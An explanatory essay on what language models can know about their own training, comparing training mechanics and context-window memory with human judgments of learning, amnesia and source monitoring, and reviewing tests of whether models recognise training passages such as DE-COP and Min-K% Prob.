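# What language models can know about how they were trained

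## How a language model is trained and what it keeps

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers run a training program over trillions of tokens of text instead of entering its knowledge by hand. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token the model predicts. People sometimes ask the finished model about itself, such as which books its training data contained, how recent its information is, whether its developers trained it to refuse certain requests, or which company made it. The model's answer to such a question is a self-report.

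People answer questions about what they know partly by remembering how they learned it. A woman who says she knows the French Revolution fairly well may be thinking of a term she spent on it at school. A language model can't remember its training, but it still answers such questions, and users act on the answers, for instance when they decide whether to check a model's account of recent events against a newspaper. The possible basis for these answers depends on what training leaves in the model.

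### One sentence in pretraining

Most AI companies publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes the training of a family of its models, with 7 billion or 32 billion weights, from the first stage to the last. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the models train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code.

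Suppose one of those web pages contains the invented sentence "The Tarn Bridge reopened on 4 May 2021." Before the model processes it, software splits the text into tokens, joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length, 8,192 tokens in the case of Olmo 3. The page about the bridge may end up between a recipe and a piece of code, and may be split between two sequences. Each sequence then goes into a batch with others. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, a batch holds 4 million tokens, or about 500 sequences.

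At each position in the sequence the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The Tarn Bridge reopened on 4" the actual next token is "May". Say the model gave it a probability of 0.10. The training program turns this into an error, the loss, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability: −ln(0.10) is about 2.3. A probability of 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.69, and complete certainty a loss of zero. The program averages the loss over the whole batch and works out, for each weight, how much a tiny change in that weight would raise or lower the average. That quantity is the gradient. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

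new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, it peaks at 0.0003 and falls to a tenth of that by the end. The training program also rescales each step using running averages of earlier gradients, which do not ship with the model. Unless the rest of the batch offset the change, the model now gives "May" a slightly higher probability in that place. The program then clears the batch from memory and loads the next one. It does this more than 1.4 million times for the smaller model, in a single pass through the data.

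No step in this procedure records that it took place. A page of a thousand tokens makes up one four-thousandth of its batch, and the program makes a single set of changes to the weights for the whole batch. Every later update changes the same weights again. In the ordinary procedure, the program does not give the model the page's web address, the step number or the date of training, so the weights hold no entry with a source, a date or a place in a sequence that the model could look up. The model may still learn that the bridge reopened on 4 May 2021, but this implies only that the page came later.

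The developer does have the record. Ettinger and colleagues released the training data, the logs and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at points during training. An outsider can search the data for the sentence about the bridge, but the model cannot do this when it answers a question.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes training as lossy compression of the training data into the weights. It separates knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which a model can use whatever the wording, from memorization, which is tied to particular training examples, such as one exact sentence stating that fact. Models do both, and they can reproduce some passages word for word. But a model may retain very little from a single mention of a fact. In the paper's experiments, small models trained on biographies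 of invented people first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. They learned which person had which birthplace or employer only after a long plateau in performance, which lasted longer when there were more people.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, a model continues any text it receives but does not reliably behave like an assistant, so developers train it further. Olmo 3 first went through midtraining on another 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering, and then through a shorter stage on long documents. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that midtraining is now common. Midtraining also makes the stages less distinct, since the Olmo 3 team deliberately included instruction-following examples in it before fine-tuning began.

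Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a response that the developer wants. For example, a request might ask whether the Tarn Bridge is open, and the response might give the date and politely advise checking with the local council. The program computes the same kind of error as before, usually on the response alone, adjusts the weights and discards the example. Direct preference optimization, which often follows, uses pairs of responses to one request and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Both stages use few examples compared with pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million supervised examples and then 150,000 pairs.

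In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers rather than on responses supplied by the developer. It receives a request, such as to count the days from 4 May to 1 June, and generates several answers. A program scores them, in this case by checking for the number 28, and the update makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Olmo 3's training relies heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check in this way. Its larger reasoning model went through 750 such updates, and a later version went through 2,300. The score changes the weights through the update, but in the standard procedure the model never processes the score as text. The program discards the answers after the update.

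Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change how a model tends to respond but, like pretraining, leave it with no record of the training events that changed it.

### Weights and the context window

While a model answers, it can also use the text in its context window, which includes the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any documents the user has supplied. As it processes this text, the model computes internal numbers called activations, which are lost when the session ends. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) places information from training in the weights and information from the current input in the activations, a division it describes as slightly oversimplified.

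If a user pastes the sentence about the Tarn Bridge into a conversation and later asks where the date came from, the model can point to that message. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for judging where a memory or a piece of knowledge came from. In a conversation this can be trivial, because the model doesn't need to infer the source if it is still in the context window. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell words they had received from words they had generated, and attributed the near-perfect scores on generated words to those words still being in the context window.

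Order works in a similar way. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, showed models two short segments of a book and asked which came first. With a relevant 250-word excerpt in the context window, the best models were right up to 95% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned two models on the full text of the books and asked the same questions without an excerpt. These models did no better than before fine-tuning, which was close to guessing. People who had finished one of the novels about a week earlier were right 64% of the time on 50-word segments. The two fine-tuned models were small and date from 2024, so the result does not rule out that some kind of training could store order in weights. It shows that ordinary next-token training on a book need not do so, even when the same model can answer the question with the text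 in its context window.

Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, later looked for the mechanism in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*. They put an entire novel into the context window of two Llama models from Meta. They found an internal signal that tracks position in the text, and a single component that retrieves the signal when the model has to compare two segments. Shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences, which wrecks the plot, made no significant difference to the scores. The models were using position, which the weights do not receive for pretraining documents.

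Some chatbots have a "memory" feature that carries notes from one conversation to the next. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) lists this kind of external storage as a separate form of memory, alongside weights and the context window. The model receives the notes as text in its context window. They can include what a user said last month, but they include information about the model's training only if someone has written it down.

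Information in a model's weights can also conflict with information in its context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of Argentina's men's football team, world champions from 2022 until the final of 2026. A model trained between those dates will have learned that Argentina are the champions. A newer article in the context window may contradict this, and the learned fact has no label marking it as older.

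### Episodic and semantic memory

The distinction psychologists make between episodic and semantic memory fits this contrast fairly well. Endel Tulving introduced it in 1972, and Hoerl and McCormack (2024) trace its development in *The history of episodic memory*. Tulving first defined episodic memory as storing "information about temporally dated episodes or events" and how they relate in time and space. It is memory of particular past events as events one lived through. Semantic memory is general knowledge that a person holds without recalling learning it. In an example from *How do episodic and semantic memory contribute to episodic foresight*, knowing that Canadian winters are cold is semantic memory, while remembering a walk one took through snowy Ottawa two winters ago is episodic memory.

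A language model's weights resemble semantic memory in that they let the model answer questions about the world without tying the answers to the texts it learned from. Pink and colleagues drew that parallel in 2024. They also compared the context window to human working memory, which holds what a person is currently attending to, though the context window has a far larger capacity.

A model could have dates, and facts about itself, without episodic memory. Hoerl and McCormack point out that Tulving came to treat dates as something semantic memory can hold like any other fact. On their reading, awareness of oneself in time is what distinguishes episodic memory. Nearly everyone knows their date of birth from parents and documents, without remembering being born. Psychologists call some knowledge of this sort personal semantics, and *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* cites it as a case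 of memory that concerns the self without being episodic. A model's knowledge of its own cutoff, the date at which its information ends, could be the same kind of knowledge.

Klein (2013) criticizes the distinction in *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations*, arguing that semantic memory has the core features usually reserved for episodic memory, and that recollection depends more on what happens at retrieval, including a sense of ownership and of subjective time, than on a separate store. The comparison with language models still holds, since an ordinary model has no store of training events and, as far as anyone has shown, no way of retrieving them as its own past. But it fails in two other respects. Weights also hold habits of response and some verbatim text, which are not general knowledge. And a healthy adult can check semantic knowledge against memories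 of studying, which psychologists have examined through judgments of learning (estimates of what one will later remember) and through patients with amnesia.

### Four things a model might know about its training

"Knowing about its training" covers several things, and evidence about one says little about the others.

| What the model might know | A question that asks for it | Where the true answer lies |
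|---|---|---|
| Which texts it saw | Did your training data include this novel? | The developer's data files |
| When they came and where they end | Which of these facts did you learn first? When does your knowledge end? | Training logs; the dates of the documents |
| Which behaviors training gave it | Do you tend to recommend risky investments? | The fine-tuning data; tests of the model's behavior |
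| Who trained it | Which company made you? | The developer |

Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so a model doesn't process documents in the order they were written, and the last page it processes may date from 2009. A knowledge cutoff describes the dates of the documents, so a model could in principle estimate its cutoff well without being able to tell the order in which it processed them.

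Unlike a training text, a trained behavior can still be observed in the model. A model trained to recommend risky investments still recommends them, whether or not the examples that taught it still exist. The developer's name leaves no trace in the weights unless it appears in the training text, because the same data, program and random settings would produce essentially the same weights whichever company ran them.

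### Three substitutes for memory

Without a record of events, a model must get any correct answer about its training from another source. The question of when a model's knowledge ends can show how the three possible sources differ.

Traces in the weights are effects of training that could inform a model's answers. For example, a model might know a lot about events up to one spring and little about the following summer, and this difference could influence the date it gives for its training cutoff. A trace can remain after the model loses the ability to use it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one new fact after another until it could no longer answer questions about some earlier ones. When training had consisted of repeating a statement of the fact, the statement still kept about 69% of the increase in log probability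 that training had given it. This result doesn't establish whether a model can use such a trace to say something about its own training.

A model may learn its cutoff date from text that states it. The developer can put the date in the instructions at the start of each conversation, or in fine-tuning examples where the assistant gives it. Pretraining data are a poorer source because most of their text about AI systems describes earlier models. To add information about the new model, developers can generate documents about it and train on them.

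A model needs neither to make inferences from general knowledge of AI systems. It may have learned from its training data that chatbots are usually released some months after their data ends. It can then produce a plausible date, much as an outsider could.

A correct answer does not show which of these produced it. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that models may also be worse than people at evaluating where their own judgments come from, so asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, study whether models can tell which factual questions they will get right. They point out that a model that answers 90% of questions correctly can be right about its own knowledge 90% of the time by saying it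 knows every answer. Similarly, a model that said yes whenever someone asked whether a famous novel was in its training data would usually be right, even if its answer did not depend on any trace of that novel.

Experimenters can separate the possible sources of a model's answers about itself by changing one at a time. They can fine-tune a model on examples of a habit that never describe the habit, so the model has no description to repeat. They can put a false name or date in the instructions and see whether the answer follows it. They can also ask the same questions of a second model that has similar general knowledge but not the same fine-tuning. If the second model does equally well, the first model's answers probably don't depend on its fine-tuning.

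## How people judge what they have learned, with and without remembered study

People who remember studying something can use that memory to estimate how well they learned it. Psychologists have measured how much people do this, and have also studied patients who lost such memories but could still answer questions about themselves.

### Measuring a judgment of learning

In a typical experiment, a student studies pairs of words such as "ocean–tree", one pair at a time. She then makes a judgment of learning, which is an estimate of how likely she is to recall "tree" when she later sees "ocean". Dunlosky and Nelson (1994), in the *Journal of Memory and Language*, gave students ten seconds with each pair. The students rated their confidence that they would recall the second word in about ten minutes, from 0 ("definitely won't recall") to 100 ("definitely will recall"). Later a computer showed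 them each first word and they tried to type the second.

Researchers compare the estimates with the test results in two ways. Calibration is the match between the overall level of the estimates and the overall score. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* gives the example of a student who predicts 70% and scores 80%, and so is underconfident by 10 points. Resolution is the ability to tell apart the items one will remember and the items one will forget. Researchers usually measure it with the gamma correlation. Suppose a student produces these results:

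| Word pair | Judgment | Recalled on the test? |
|---|---|---|
| ocean–tree | 90 | yes |
| candle–fox | 70 | no |
| river–coat | 60 | yes |
| table–horn | 40 | yes |
| button–lake | 20 | no |

To compute gamma, a researcher compares every recalled item with every forgotten one, which gives six comparisons here. If the student gave the recalled item the higher judgment, the comparison counts as concordant (C). If she gave it the lower judgment, it counts as discordant (D). Ties don't count. The student ranked "candle–fox" above both "river–coat" and "table–horn", which makes two discordant comparisons, and the other four are concordant:

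gamma = (C − D) / (C + D) = (4 − 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33

A gamma of 1 would mean she ranked every recalled pair above every forgotten one, and a gamma of 0 would mean her ranking did no better than chance. Her calibration is good, since her judgments average 56 and she recalled 60% of the pairs. If she had halved every judgment, her gamma would still be 0.33, but she would have been badly underconfident.

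Gamma also deals with the problem of the model that claims to know every answer and is right 90% of the time. A student who gives every pair the same judgment may be perfectly calibrated, but her gamma is undefined because all her comparisons are ties.

### Immediate and delayed judgments

Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky reported in 1991 that students judged their learning much more accurately after a short delay. The students judged how well they had learned each word pair, either immediately after studying it or after a delay filled with other pairs. The average gamma, a measure of how well the judgments predicted later recall, was about 0.38 for the immediate judgments and 0.90 for the delayed ones.

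They explained this by what the student can retrieve when she makes her judgment. Immediately after study, "tree" is still in her short-term memory, so it comes to mind easily whether or not she will know it in ten minutes. After a delay, she has to retrieve it from long-term memory, as she will on the test. A more recent experiment, in *I remember it now, so I'll remember it later*, fits this account. Participants' judgments correlated better with an immediate test than with a later one, which suggests that people predict their future memory from what they have in mind now. Koriat and Bjork (2005) note that the delay helps only if the student sees "ocean" alone when she makes her judgment. If she sees both words, she can't find out whether she could have produced "tree" herself.

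The 1994 experiment tested whether delay also helps people notice which ways of studying work. Thirty-six students studied 60 pairs of unrelated words. They were told to form a mental image joining the two words for half of the pairs and to repeat the other half aloud. They later recalled 59% of the pairs they had imagined and 25% of those they repeated. Earlier researchers had found that students' immediate judgments barely reflected this kind of advantage, even though the students knew which method they had just used. When Dunlosky and Nelson had students wait at least 30 seconds before judging, the students gave higher ratings to the pairs they had imagined.

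Spellman and Bjork (1992), in *When Predictions Create Reality*, objected that a delayed judgment may change the memory it is supposed to measure. To make the judgment, the student silently tries to recall "tree". If she succeeds, the attempt is also practice, which improves later recall. If she fails, she gives a low rating and gets no practice. Her prediction is then accurate partly because making it affected what she later recalls.

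Good experimental evidence supports this objection. In one test, some students saw each pair again for one second shortly after judging it, so that the forgotten pairs got extra study too. Their delayed judgments from the first word alone had a gamma of 0.39, no better than the 0.46 for judgments made with both words in view. Students who did not see the pairs again showed the usual advantage for judgments from the first word alone, with a gamma of 0.72 against 0.43.

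So the very high figures probably overstate how well people can assess an undisturbed memory. Some of the rise in gamma could also come from how people use the scale. *Judgments of Learning at Delays* reports that more than half of delayed judgments fall at the two ends of the scale, whereas immediate judgments mostly fall in the middle. But under both the original explanation and the objection, the student tries to recall the word and reports how it went.

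A language model can do something similar by attempting a question before it rates its own knowledge. Neither the student nor the model has to remember studying to do this. The student's word, though, comes from a particular occasion, because "ocean" and "tree" have no special connection outside the list she studied.

### The cues people use

People's judgments of what they have learned could be accurate because they sense directly how strong a memory is, or because they infer it from cues. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argued that they infer it, often without being aware of doing so. He sorted the cues into three classes. Intrinsic cues are properties of the material, such as an obvious link between two words. Extrinsic cues are conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions. Mnemonic cues come from the learner's own experience with an item, including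 how easily it comes to mind and whether the learner remembers getting it right on an earlier test.

His first experiment compared how the difficulty of the material and repetition affected recall and judgments of learning. Thirty-two Hebrew-speaking students studied lists of 50 word pairs. A separate group had estimated how many people out of 100 would remember each pair, and their average estimates ran from 22 for "citizen–fox" to 99 for "cow–milk". Half of the students studied the same list twice, with a test after each round. Their recall rose by 30 percentage points between the rounds, but their judgments rose by only 16. Across all the students, recall was 29 points higher for easy pairs than for hard pairs, and judgments were 35 points higher.

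The students gave difficulty slightly too much weight in their judgments and repetition far too little. Those who repeated the list were underconfident by about 5 points in the first round and 18 in the second, even though they had just completed a full cycle of study and testing. If the students had been judging by the strength of their memories, difficulty and repetition should have affected their judgments about as much as they affected recall.

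Their resolution also improved, with gamma rising from 0.58 to 0.67. Koriat attributed this to students relying less on the material itself and more on mnemonic cues. Consistent with this, their judgments became less closely tied to the rated difficulty of the pairs. But gamma also rose from 0.59 to 0.65 among students who had a new list in the second round, so at least some of the gain came from experience with the task.

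The type of material can influence people so strongly that they misjudge which items they have learned better. Koriat describes an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which participants studied related pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had done so eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, though they had judged the related ones to be better learned.

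People use their memory of earlier tests to judge what they have learned. Bridgid Finn and Janet Metcalfe studied this in papers from 2007 and 2008. When students judged the same pairs a second time, immediately after restudying them, their judgments matched their results on the first test better than their results on the next one. In another experiment, students saw some pairs five times before the first test and once after it, and other pairs once before and five times after. They ended up recalling both sets about equally well, but they were more confident of recalling the pairs they had seen five times before the first test, which they had been more likely to get right on that test. Since students saw every pair six times in total, general familiarity doesn't easily explain the difference. They seem to have relied on their memory of how they did on the first test, which was already out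 of date.

Ease can mislead people as well. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) had people answer general-knowledge questions and predict, for each answer, whether they would later recall having given it without seeing the question again. People were more confident about answers that had come to mind quickly, but they recalled more of the answers that had taken longer. This is probably because a long search leaves more to remember. Ease is still often a good cue in ordinary study, because people generally remember items better if they learned them easily (Koriat, 2008). Dunlosky and Thiede conclude in *Metamemory* that the accuracy of a memory judgment depends on how informative its cues are.

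People can make much of this inference without remembering studying. They can see that "cow–milk" is easier to remember than "citizen–fox", and Koriat cites several experiments in which one participant's judgments moderately predicted what another participant would remember. A language model can make the same kind of estimate from the topic and wording of a question. It also has some information about particular answers in the probabilities it gives them. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence scores computed from these probabilities usually separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words. A model's stated confidence leaves out some of the available evidence, as a student's judgment does after a second round of study.

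In these respects people and models differ mostly in how much information they have and how well they use it. Memory of events is a difference in kind, because a model can't look back at its attempts in training. The students in Finn and Metcalfe's study could think back to a test they had failed, and even when this misled them, it was information about one occasion in their own past.

### Knowing oneself without remembering one's life

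Patients with amnesia show what people can know about themselves without remembering events from their lives. A well-known case is K.C., a Canadian man who suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, at age 30. He kept much of his general knowledge and could still play chess. He knew that his family owned a summer cottage and where it was, but he could not recall anything that had happened there, or any other event from his life.

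In 1993, Tulving reported a test of K.C.'s knowledge of his own personality. On two occasions K.C. judged how well a list of trait adjectives described him, and his answers agreed with each other 78% of the time. K.C.'s mother described him using the same words, and her answers agreed with his 73% of the time. K.C.'s personality had changed after the accident, and his answers matched his new personality. He had therefore learned something about himself during years from which he could recall no events, rather than just repeating a description he had learned when his memory was intact.

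Agreement of 73% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Most people accept most flattering adjectives and reject most unflattering ones, so two people describing almost anyone would agree fairly often. K.C. also lived with his family and may have heard his mother describe him, so she was a likely source of his knowledge. A single patient doesn't show what happens in general, especially since brain injuries this severe affect more than one ability.

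In 1996, Stanley Klein, Elizabeth Loftus and John Kihlstrom described W.J., an 18-year-old student in her first year at college. After a head injury, she temporarily lost her memory of roughly the previous six or seven months, which included her whole time at college. The researchers asked her to rate how well a list of traits described her at college, once while she had amnesia and again after her memory had returned. Her two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for students without amnesia who made the ratings twice over a similar interval.

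W.J. could have given consistent answers by describing her high-school self, so the researchers also asked her to rate herself as she was then. Her ratings of her college self during the amnesia were closer to the college ratings she gave after recovery than to the ratings of her high-school self. She apparently knew how college had changed her, though she could not recall anything that had happened there.

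W.J.'s case has a different weakness from K.C.'s. Her episodic memory was working during those months at college, so she may have used remembered events to form her view of herself and kept that view after she lost access to the events. Her ratings show that people can hold knowledge about their traits separately from memories of particular events, but not that she could have acquired it without such memories. K.C.'s answers are better evidence on that point, because he described a personality that developed after his injury.

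Neither case shows that a language model knows its own habits, but both weaken the argument that a model can't describe how it tends to behave because it can't remember its training. K.C. could describe his personality without remembering the experiences that formed it. However, he had ways of learning about himself that a model may lack. He could notice how he was acting at the moment, and other people told him about himself for years. A model can read its own earlier replies in a conversation, but in ordinary use this doesn't change its weights.

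### Keeping a fact and losing its source

People with amnesia sometimes learn a new fact but forget how they learned it, which psychologists call source amnesia. Daniel Schacter, Joanne Harbluk and Donald McLachlan studied it in a 1984 experiment with healthy volunteers and patients with memory disorders. One of two people read out facts about famous and unknown individuals, for example that a well-known entertainer's father had been a fireman. The facts were invented, so nobody could have learned them anywhere else.

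After a delay, the researchers asked participants about the individuals and, when someone answered correctly, asked where the answer had come from. The patients recalled fewer facts than the volunteers. When they did recall one, they often did not remember being told it during the experiment, and might say they had guessed it or picked it up elsewhere.

The patients' trouble with sources was not just a result of weak memory for the facts. The researchers tested healthy volunteers after a week, when the volunteers' recall of the facts had fallen to a level similar to the patients'. The volunteers sometimes mixed up which of the two people had told them a fact, but they rarely forgot that they had learned it in the experiment.

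Later work questioned whether source amnesia is an inherent part of amnesia. Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire found in 1987 that some patients with amnesia made many source errors and others few, and that the number of errors did not depend on how well the patients remembered the facts. Jeri Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire then found in 1989 that patients with damage to the frontal lobes were about as good as healthy people at recalling recently learned facts, but worse at saying where they had learned them. Judging a source therefore seems to require processes beyond storing the event, such as searching memory for details and weighing them.

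Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye developed the study of reality monitoring, a form of source monitoring in which a person decides whether a memory came from the outside world or from her own imagination. On their account, she infers the source from the character of the memory, since memories don't carry labels that name their source. A memory of something she saw or heard tends to include sights, sounds and a setting, while a memory of something she thought up tends to include traces of the effort of thinking it up. Someone who vividly imagines locking the door may later be sure that she locked it.

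A language model's knowledge from pretraining also lacks a source label, and inferring the source would be harder for a model than for people. People can reason from memories of a page layout, a room or a conversation, but a model that has learned when a bridge reopened has no such memories. It may be able to guess that the date came from a local newspaper, because local newspapers usually report such events. A patient who says he must have read a fact in a magazine may be reasoning in the same way, and both guesses could be plausible but wrong.

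### When the conversation keeps the record

In a conversation, a model has a record of where each word came from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, from July 2026, tests how well models use this record, with word pairs from an earlier study of people. It covers six openly available models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and two of Meta's Llama models. For some pairs, the model received both words and had to copy the second. For others, it received only the first and made up a partner for it. It then had to say whether the second word came from the user or from itself.

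When the question came right after the pair, the models had more trouble with the user's words than with their own, often because they had miscopied the user's words. The smallest Gemma model miscopied 63% of them when it had to do the whole task in a single reply. If a model has replaced the user's word with its own, it is no longer clear who supplied the word. Accuracy was generally above 90% for words that a model had copied correctly.

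In a second experiment, designed more like a human memory test, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs in one conversation before judging where each second word had come from. Without feedback, its accuracy averaged 76% for the user's words and 38% for its own. The researchers compared this with Johnson and Raye's account, in which external information is easier to identify after a delay because it has more perceptual detail.

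The researchers' own analysis suggests a simpler explanation, which is that most of the models were largely favoring one answer. A model that always answers "from the user" will be right about all of the user's words and none of its own. To separate this bias from real discrimination, the researchers computed d′, which is 0 when a model can't tell the two kinds of word apart, whichever answer it prefers. For most of the models, d′ was close to 0 in the runs without feedback. One Gemma model got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. These models' scores are therefore weak evidence of anything like perceptual detail.

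Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, was the exception, scoring a d′ of about 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. A d′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct for a model with no preference for either answer. Llama 3.3 did well on the same task with the same kind of record as the other models, so the record was usable, but most of them did not use it.

Feedback on each answer brought the average scores for both kinds of word to about 57%, but the smallest Gemma model began to give the wrong source more often than the right one. Llama 3.3 became slightly better at telling the sources apart in the runs with 10 pairs, but it now tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Across all the models in this experiment, confidence was almost unrelated to whether an answer was correct. Similarly, in the earlier human study, people were as sure of their wrong attributions as of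 their right ones for words they had imagined.

These results come from six versions of a few models, and larger or newer ones may do better. The researchers also left the context window at their software's default length. If some conversations exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have dropped out, and the models would have had to judge the source of words no longer in their input.

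## Recognizing passages from the training data

Whether a language model can recognize passages from its training data matters to authors who suspect that a company trained a model on their books, and to researchers who need to know whether test questions were in a model's training data. Developers rarely publish this data, so outsiders try to work out from a model's behavior whether it was trained on a given text, which computer scientists call membership inference.

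A researcher can ask the model directly whether it recognizes the text, see whether it picks the text from several options, or measure the probability it assigns to each token. Only asking directly produces a self-report. A researcher who measures probabilities asks no question and decides from the numbers whether the text looks familiar to the model.

### Asking outright

There is little evidence on direct questions. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) includes a small test of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the researchers were using to assess published studies. To check whether it had seen the studies before, they asked whether it recalled each of 180 papers, and it reported recalling 14. They also asked for the size of each paper's main effect, measured as Cohen's d. None of the figures it recalled was within 0.2 of the published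 value.

The wrong figures don't prove that the model was wrong to claim it recalled the 14 papers. A person can remember reading a paper and forget its main statistic, and a model could learn about a paper from citations that never give the number. The 166 other answers don't prove that those papers were missing from the training data, either. Only Anthropic could check what the training data contained, so an outsider can't score either kind of answer.

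Outsiders can check whether a model wrote a given text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written texts that one of the ten had generated. A model that always said no would be right about 90% of the time, and most of the models did worse. Most of them rarely said yes. When the models had to name the writer from a list of all ten, their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. The texts were model outputs, not training data, so the result is only a parallel. But it suggests that a model can say no out of habit, much as most of the Gemma and Llama models favored one answer when asked who had supplied a word.

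### Picking the original from its paraphrases

A multiple-choice test avoids this problem, because the model can't decline every option. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for books. The researchers take a passage of about 128 tokens from a novel and have Claude 2.0, an older Anthropic model, write three paraphrases. The model under test receives all four versions, labeled A to D, and has to pick the one that appears word for word in the book. Models tend to prefer certain letters whatever the options are, so the researchers repeat the question with the versions in all 24 possible orders. They use roughly 30 passages from each book and score the book by the share of correct answers.

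Their collection contains 165 books. Some came out in 2023 or later, after the tested models' training data ended, so those models can't have trained on them. The others, many of them best-sellers, came out in 2021 or earlier. The researchers left out books from 2022 because they weren't sure which models had data from that year. They called the older books "suspect" because they didn't know which ones the developers had used.

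On the suspect books, ChatGPT picked the original 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, but that is the wrong baseline for judging whether the models were trained on these books.

Suppose a model takes this test on *The Ferryman's Ledger*, an invented novel from 2015. The test has 720 questions, from 30 passages in 24 orders each, and the model answers 396 of them correctly, or 55%. Guessing would get about 25%. Suppose the same model also takes the test on 20 novels that came out after its training data ended. It can't remember these books but still averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between books, so it must be using something other than memory. Perhaps the paraphrases are blander than the originals, or contain phrases that chatbots use more than novelists do.

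The model scored 30 points above chance on *The Ferryman's Ledger*, but it also averages 25 points above chance on new novels, which it can't have trained on. The book's score is one standard deviation above that average, and if the scores follow a bell curve, about one new novel in six would score at least as high. So the test gives little reason to think that the model trained on the book. If another novel from 2015 scored 78%, it would be 5.6 standard deviations above the average, which would be strong evidence that the model trained on it.

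Duarte and colleagues therefore compare suspect books with new ones. They measure the separation with the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen suspect book scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The AUC uses the same pairwise comparisons as gamma, so the student who ranked four pairs out of six correctly would have an AUC of 0.67. Their method averaged 0.92 across five models whose token probabilities the researchers could read.

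The comparison with new books is valid only if old and new books differ in nothing else that affects the test. To check whether the older originals were easier to spot, the researchers gave the test to ten people, who averaged 34% and did better on the new books, the opposite of the models' pattern. This is some evidence that the older originals were not easier, but some of the ten were not native English speakers, and people may miss features of wording that a model can use. Claude 2.1 also separated old from new books less well when ChatGPT had written the paraphrases (an AUC of 0.88, against 0.95 with Claude's own), so its success depended partly on which model wrote them.

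A book's fame is harder to rule out as the reason a model recognizes a passage. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that best-sellers are all over the internet in quotations, blog posts and forum discussions. A model may therefore know a passage from *The Hobbit* without having trained on a copy of the book.

In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) changed one word in sentences from classic novels, such as "house" to "cottage", and compared the probabilities that language models gave the two versions. The models came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families with public training data, and an index counted how often each exact sentence appeared in that data. In more than 90% of pairs, the model gave the original a higher probability, on average about 1.5 times as high per token. But the gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times, so the preference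 seems to come from the novelist's choice of words and not from memory of the sentence. Full paraphrases and multiple-choice questions may behave differently, but scores on new books are needed to detect a preference of this kind.

Picking out a passage is also much easier than producing it. Duarte and colleagues tested this with extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. Given the first 32 tokens of passages from the suspect books, ChatGPT continued them nearly word for word in 1.4% of cases and Claude 2.1 in 8.0%. Neither did so for a new book, so a successful completion was good evidence of exposure, but the test missed almost all of the suspect passages.

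### Measuring how probable the text is

If training on a text makes its tokens more probable, a researcher can skip the questions and read the probabilities. The simplest test is the average loss over the text. In 2023 Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a refinement called Min-K% Prob. Any text contains easy tokens, so the average hides what the researchers thought was the useful difference. A text the model has not trained on is likely to contain a few words that it finds very improbable, and a text from its training data is less likely to. The test therefore looks only at the least probable tokens:

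Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the k% of tokens in the text x to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. Each token's probability is conditioned on the tokens before it. The researchers used k = 20.

For a sentence of ten tokens, the test uses the two least probable. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.002 and 0.01, the logarithms are −6.2 and −4.6, and the score is their average, −5.4. After the model trains on the sentence, the probabilities might rise to 0.05 and 0.08, and the score to −2.8. A score above some threshold counts as a sign that the text was in the training data.

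Shi and colleagues (2023) tested methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using Wikipedia pages about events. The tested models could not have trained on 394 of the pages, which covered events from 2023 onward. The other 394 were created before 2017 and were probably in the training data. Min-K% Prob, which scores a text by its least likely tokens, reached an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for average loss.

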